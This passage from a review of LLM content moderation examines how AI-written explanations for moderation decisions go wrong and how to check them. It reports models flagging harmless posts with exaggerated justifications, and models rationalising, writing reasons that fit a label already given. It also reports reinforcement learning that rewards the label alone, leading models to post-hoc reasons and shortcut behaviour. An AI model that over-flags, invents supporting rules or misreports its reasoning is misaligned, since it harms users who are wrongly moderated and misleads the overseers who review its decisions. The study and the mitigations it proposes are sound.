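Liartis and colleagues link the exaggeration to how readily the system flagged tweets. When the system wrongly flagged a tweet, its explanation tended to add irrelevant or excessive detail to support the decision. This fits the lower ratings for Greek, where the Claude version's precision was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for English.

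Some of the strong language may also have come from the prompt. The researchers instructed the model to reuse the wording of a term's description in its explanation whenever the system found a listed term. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written those descriptions from dictionary entries, emphasizing why and when each term is offensive.

*LLM-Mod* (Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues, 2024) contains earlier examples. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the rules of several Reddit communities. A post in a debating community said that "He's a Jolly Good Fellow" was a simple tune for simple minds. GPT-3.5 judged that the post broke the rule against being rude or hostile to other users, and explained that the tone was derogatory towards people who enjoy the song. The researchers thought the language was exaggerated but not aimed at any member. In a community for jokes, the model flagged a pun on "straight" for targeting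 a sexual orientation. When a researcher replied that the joke did not discriminate, the model withdrew its judgement.

In both cases the model cited a genuine rule but overstated how far the post went. It quickly reversed its judgment of the pun, which suggests that its assessment of the harm was not firm. GPT-3.5 could also define terms in a rule consistently, such as "neutral stance", yet fail to flag a post that arguably took a side. The model is now several generations old. Kolla and colleagues also chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

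### Evidence that models understand a rule's purpose

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) found that models do not apply rules only by their wording, although these failures might suggest that they do. Their five experiments tested 13 models on short stories in which a rule's wording and purpose could conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb customers. The wording prohibits a well-behaved service dog but allows a squawking parrot, even though only the parrot defeats the rule's purpose.

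In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character had broken the rule. The rule's wording and its purpose both influenced the people and every model. Violating the wording raised the models' ratings by 2.6 to 4.2 points and people's ratings by about 3. Violating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 3.2 points. The models behaved similarly on stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training ended, so they were not simply repeating published answers.

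A later experiment with four newer, mostly smaller models varied the instructions and reversed the scale. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78).

This is good evidence that models can look beyond a rule's wording, but judging severity in moderation is harder. The stories stated the rule's purpose and all the relevant facts, whereas a post may leave out both. The models also had to judge only whether someone had broken a rule, not how badly. The difference from Lu and colleagues' results may come partly from what "purpose" means in each study. A model can understand the purpose of a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, and still miss the purpose of a post, such as an image of an injury meant to teach first aid.

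### Whether the explanation causes the misjudgement

In several of these studies, the explanation came after the judgement, so it could not have caused the error. Sun and colleagues asked for the score before the reason, Chance and Chang asked for the label before the reasoning, and FLAN-U-PaLM also gave its answer first. When the answer comes first, only the request for a reason, or private reasoning beforehand, could have influenced the judgement.

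With an explanation-first prompt, calling the daft brush remark "a hostile personal attack" could lead the model to choose level 3. The available evidence does not show that this usually happens:

- **Derogatory terms:** Liartis and colleagues found that an early prompt tended to flag every use of a listed term. They then had the model identify the term's meaning and consider a neutral reading before it decided, which seemed to reduce the problem. They checked this on small samples and give no figures.
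- **Missing context:** Lu and colleagues added advice to consider a rule's separate conditions and how they interact. Macro-F1 for judging whether the evidence was sufficient changed by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. The decision still came before the rationale, so this tested extra advice more than written reasoning.
- **Image descriptions:** DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched people's scores about as well as DeepSeek-V3 did (correlations of 0.76 and 0.78).
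- **Rules and their purposes:** Nunes and colleagues varied how much five reasoning models reasoned before answering. Three showed no significant change. GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to a rule's wording.

More reasoning therefore made little difference or, in two cases, made the models slightly less strict. But none of these studies measured severity on a policy's own scale with and without an explanation. The forum could measure this by giving one model the same posts with three prompts that ask for the severity alone, the severity and then an explanation, or an explanation and then the severity. If the model was equally harsh with all three, the explanation would reveal the misjudgement, not cause it. If only the explanation-first prompt made it harsher, the written reasoning would be the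 likely cause.

The forum would need more than 100 posts to detect a small effect. In the earlier example, the average error of 0.27 comes from 90 posts and has a standard error of about 0.06. If two prompts made independent errors, a difference between them of less than about 0.17 of a level could easily be due to chance.

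## Ways to get explanations without losing accuracy

A service that needs explanations for moderation decisions can change either the request or the model. Changing the request is cheaper and works with a model the service already uses. Each method in the table removes only some errors, so a service would normally combine several.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
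|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | Policy, post, request for both | Label, then explanation | An error in the explanation that changes the label | An explanation that defends a wrong label |
| Separate later call | Policy and post; then the same with the label added | Label; then explanation in a second answer | Any effect of the request on the label | An explanation that defends a wrong label |
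| Rule number | Policy with numbered rules, post | The number of the rule broken | Invented and misquoted rules | A real rule that does not apply |
| Checked quotation | Policy, post, label | A quotation that software has found in the policy | Invented and altered quotations | A genuine quotation that does not apply |
| Severity field | Policy with defined levels, post, rule | A level | A penalty based on the tone of the explanation | A level that depends on facts missing from the post |

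### Asking for the explanation later

With a label-first prompt, the request for an explanation may still shift the label slightly. Asking for the explanation in a separate, later call removes that influence. In the first call, the software sends the policy and the post and asks only for the label. After storing the label, it sends all three back and asks for the reason. The labels are then exactly as accurate as label-only ones, but the service gives up any accuracy gain from asking for reasons in the first call, such as the small gain that FLAN-U-PaLM seemed to show.

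Asking for the explanation in a second call keeps it from affecting the label, but can lead the model to rationalise, or construct a reason to fit a decision already made. Because the label is now in the prompt, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) deliberately used this tendency in *SMARTER*. They had small models explain why posts deserved each of several labels, including wrong ones, and used the arguments for wrong labels as training examples of what to avoid.

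The service could instead withhold the label from the second call, so that the model explains how the rules apply and reaches its own label. The service keeps the explanation if the two labels match and has a person decide if they differ. The model can't tailor this explanation to the first label, but it may make the same mistake twice. Matching labels also don't prove that the explanation describes what led to the first label. The moderation studies discussed here did not test this variant.

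*RealGuard* (2026) ties the explanation more closely to the decision. Its guard model computes its answer in internal states instead of words, and a separate decoder turns those states into a short explanation when an auditor wants one. But the decoder also receives the text under review, so it could write a plausible explanation from that text alone.

### Rule numbers and checked quotations

The surest way to prevent misquoted rules is to keep the model from writing out the rules. The prompt can ask for a rule number, and the software can copy that rule's text into the statement it sends to the user. Similarly, Alibaba's guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) first outputs a single token that identifies a risk category. The service can define these categories in the prompt, and the token's probability serves as a confidence score. The model writes an explanation only if the software lets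 it continue.

Constrained decoding can limit the output to rule numbers that exist, but the Mastodon study showed that a valid output may still be a poor judgement. A rule number also doesn't show how the rule applies. Yes-or-no questions about the relevant facts can supply part of that explanation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, had a model at Meta give a first decision, answer questions such as whether the post contained a link, and then give a final decision. On one task, the share of violations it could catch at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%. The gain is in how well the model's score separates violations from allowed posts, so it matters most to a service that sets its own threshold.

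When rules are long, a rule number may not identify the relevant sentence, so a quotation is more useful. The largest detailed test of checked quotations comes from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Its software accepted quotations that matched the source exactly or differed only in capitals, minor symbols, formatting or an ellipsis in the middle.

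Each model's pass rate for quotations was between 66% and 100%, and only three smaller models fell below 94%. The allowances raised the pass rate of one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 45% for exact matches to 69% overall. But accepting an ellipsis in a policy quotation is risky because leaving out words can reverse a rule's meaning, as in "Do not … give things away", which uses only words from the forum's rule 2, in the right order.

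A quotation that software cannot find in the source text is not necessarily invented. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that software found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations in the stored text about plants and animals. Some of the others failed to match because the database stored quotation marks differently or the model had quoted from another field.

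Genuine quotations often failed to support the whole claim. In the medical test, a judge model found full support for only 34% to 79% of the claims that had a verified quotation. Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, yet its quotations fully supported just 38% of the claims they accompanied. Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. One answer said when in pregnancy to start taking aspirin, but its quotation gave only the dose and purpose. A moderation model could quote rule 3 correctly and then add that it applies "even if the person agrees".

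Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the guidelines. When the judge searched the sections Opus had read, the share of all Opus's claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%. Most models also did better when the prompt told them to quote support for every point. These rates may not carry over to moderation, where a one-sentence reason contains fewer details but it can be harder to judge whether a rule applies. The medical judge agreed well with two of the researchers (kappa 0.86 and 0.81), but the two people who reviewed disputed Bluesky posts had a kappa of only 0.25 on policy support.

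Severity needs its own field, because otherwise a moderator has to infer the level from the adjectives in the explanation. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that gives its judgement, the categories violated and a written critique separately. A severity field would be a fourth part, with its scale defined in the policy. This should make the severity level easier to check, though none of the studies here measured whether a separate field also makes the level more accurate.

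### One post through the full sequence

Suppose the forum defines its severity levels for rule 3. Level 1 covers a number that its owner has already posted on the forum, level 2 covers any other number, and level 3 covers a post that urges members to harass the owner. Marta's post then goes through six steps:

1. **Label:** The software sends the policy and the post. The model answers "violates", and the software stores the label and its probability.
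2. **Rule and severity:** The software sends the policy and post again with the label. The model answers "rule 3, level 2".
3. **Explanation:** The software asks for a quotation and one sentence of reasoning. The model writes: "Do not share another person's contact details." The post gives Marta's phone number.
4. **Failed check:** The software searches the policy, does not find the quotation and rejects the explanation. It tells the model why and asks once more.
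5. **Passed check:** The model now quotes "Do not post another person's address or phone number." The software finds this sentence and confirms that it belongs to rule 3, the rule from step 2.
6. **Review:** A moderator confirms that the rule covers the post and that the severity is right. The forum removes the post and sends the statement.

The rejected quotation would have widened rule 3 to cover email addresses. The software cannot detect a wrong severity level, though. If Marta posted her own number last week, the correct level is 1, but the model doesn't have that information unless the forum supplies her earlier posts.

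The forum should allow only one or two retries. With unlimited attempts, the model would eventually quote a real sentence whether or not it applied. If the model still cannot find a rule against the post after those retries, it may have been wrong to flag it.

### Training models to explain

Training changes how the model writes explanations. In an early example, *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) gave GPT-3.5 posts from eight collections of offensive speech, with the correct labels and notes from human annotators, and had it write explanations. They then trained open models on 52,137 examples to write an explanation followed by the label, and trained them further on up to 256 posts per label from each new dataset.

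*SMARTER* starts from models trained this way and adds a second stage, direct preference optimisation. The model writes one explanation for a post's correct label and others for wrong labels, and training makes the first more likely relative to the others. On one dataset, this raised the macro-F1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.64.

Both projects also trained models on labels alone. The table compares macro-F1 on three tests. COT-T5-XL is a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on step-by-step explanations.

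| Test | Model | With explanations | Labels only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive or normal | Llama 2 13B | 0.64 | 0.72 | Nghiem and Daumé |
| Hateful, offensive or normal | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.72 | Nghiem and colleagues |
| Explicit, implicit or no hate | Llama 2 13B | 0.66 | 0.64 | Nghiem and Daumé |
| Explicit, implicit or no hate | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | Nghiem and colleagues |
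| Six kinds of implicit hate | COT-T5-XL | 0.56 | 0.38 | Nghiem and Daumé |
| Six kinds of implicit hate | COT-T5-XL | 0.59 | 0.64 | Nghiem and colleagues |
| Six kinds of implicit hate | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | Nghiem and colleagues |

The explanation-trained models did worse on the first test and better on the second. The large gain on the third test in *HateCOT* probably reflects a weak baseline, since the same model trained on labels alone scored 0.38 there and 0.64 in the other project.

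None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the explanations, because the label-only models trained on every available post from the dataset, while the others trained first on other collections and then on between 6% and 57% of those posts. The results do show that explanations can make up for a shortage of labelled posts, at least in larger models. The two smallest models in *HateCOT*, with 0.8 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned to write explanations but showed no clear gain in accuracy.

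Both projects checked the explanations as well as the labels, but not for every possible error. For *HateCOT*, crowdworkers compared the explanations each model gave for 50 posts before and after training. The majority preferred the later version for 88% of COT-T5-XL's posts and 56% of Llama 2 13B's. For *SMARTER*, GPT-4o-mini found that at least 96% of explanations supported the model's label. But GPT-4o-mini was not shown the post, so explanations with invented facts would pass, as would persuasive arguments for wrong labels. Llama must have chosen many wrong labels, since its macro-F1 on the first test was 0.64.

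In *CHAIRO*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a rule, some similar cases and its reasoning before the label. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the rules and reasoning for the training examples. The average F1 was 89.2 out of 100, compared with 83.9 after training on reasoning without explicit rules. They did not train a label-only version, so these figures can't show whether explaining helped or hurt accuracy.

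Three experienced annotators preferred *CHAIRO*'s rules to rules based on a single post in 85% of 100 comparisons, but they did not check the explanations of individual decisions. The rules also raised the F1 of a different model from 74.3 to 88.7, but they may have revealed the correct label. One rule printed in the paper begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination", which is a verdict on the post.

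In *CHAIRO*, the model derives a new rule for each post, so a service with a written policy would be inventing policy content if it presented these rules as its own. It would be safer to show the rules to the people who write the policy and let them adopt the good ones.

### Why rewarding the label does not make the explanation true

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues used a version that compares each answer with the rest of its group:

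advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The table shows four answers about Marta's post, scored first on the label alone, then with equal weight on the label and on whether the explanation is accurate.

| Answer | Score, label only | Advantage | Score, label and explanation | Advantage |
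|---|---|---|---|---|
| violates, citing rule 3 correctly | 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| violates, citing an invented ban on advertising | 1 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| allowed, citing an invented exception for consent | 0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| allowed, claiming that the post contains no number | 0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

If training rewards only the correct label, it reinforces an answer that cites an invented ban as strongly as one with a true explanation. Scoring the explanation too favours the true one, but training still slightly reinforces the answer with the invented ban because its label is correct. If the scoring program doesn't detect the invention, training again reinforces both answers equally.

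In the Meta experiments, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward depended on the final label. The measured rate of unsupported claims fell, but mainly because the explanations made fewer claims. Liu and colleagues report that the models increasingly wrote reasons to fit the correct label, and that models which had first learned from worked examples produced more claims that the policy didn't support. Mou and colleagues also tried rewarding only the label, and their model quickly learned superficial shortcuts.

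Liu and colleagues then added rewards for a suitable length and for reasoning that a judge found consistent with the policy. Qwen3-8B's F1 on one task was 0.49 with rewards for the label and format, 0.49 with the length reward added, and 0.61 with the judge's reward as well. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. Rewarding reasoning consistent with the policy seems to have improved the labels too, though the 95% intervals overlap. Qwen3-8B has an F1 of 0.87 on this task in another table in the paper, so the gain may depend on the training set-up.

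All these versions reasoned before answering, so the experiment compares rewards and does not include a label-only model. The judge's score for the reasoning rose for most of training, but this is weak evidence that the explanations became more accurate, because training optimised that score.

The other three methods have a similar weakness, because a false reason for a correct label can enter their training data unless someone removes it. *HateCOT* and *CHAIRO* train on explanations that another model wrote to fit the correct label, and *SMARTER* trains a model to favor whatever it wrote in support of that label. Nghiem and Daumé reviewed 20 explanations from each collection and adjusted their prompts until the quality was satisfactory, but a sample that small would miss rarer errors.

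### Cost and delay

Explanations are slow mainly because a model writes them one token at a time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a guard model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning needs 101 sequential passes to reach a label, while a classifier needs one. The difference matters most for live text, because a service that checks a chatbot's answer after every sentence would have to wait for new reasoning each time.

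Na estimates that his label-only classifier, LeanGuard, needs about a hundredth of the computation of the reasoning model GuardReasoner-1B, with slightly better accuracy (F1 of 82.90 versus 82.05). His formula assumes that the model reprocesses the full input for every token it generates. Software usually stores and reuses earlier calculations, so the real saving is probably smaller, but generating tokens one at a time would still cause a delay. LeanGuard also learned a fixed set of labels, so the forum could not simply give it a new policy.

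With a general-purpose model, most of the saving comes from explaining fewer posts. Suppose the forum checks 1,000 posts and flags 40, the policy and post take up 600 tokens, and each explanation takes another 60.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explain every post in the same call | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Explain only flagged posts in a later call | 624,000 | 2,400 |

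The later calls increase the amount of text the model reads by 4% and reduce the amount it writes by 96%. Searching the policy for a quotation takes almost no compute, but each rejected quotation requires another call. If 31% of quotations failed, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the medical test, about 12 of the 40 explanations would need a second attempt.

### When to use a bare label or a human decision

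A label alone is enough for posts the service leaves up, since it owes their authors no statement of reasons. A label alone is also better for live text and for services that can tolerate very few false flags. When at most 1% of harmless texts were flagged, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. Na suggests generating a separate explanation only when one is needed for an audit.

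A person should decide when the quotation fails twice, when two calls give different labels, or when the severity depends on facts that the model doesn't have. A moderator should also confirm every level 3 decision, because a mistake at that level wrongly bans a member. The Digital Services Act also requires a person to be involved in handling complaints. The person handling a complaint should read the post and the policy before the model's explanation, which may be a fluent justification of a mistake.
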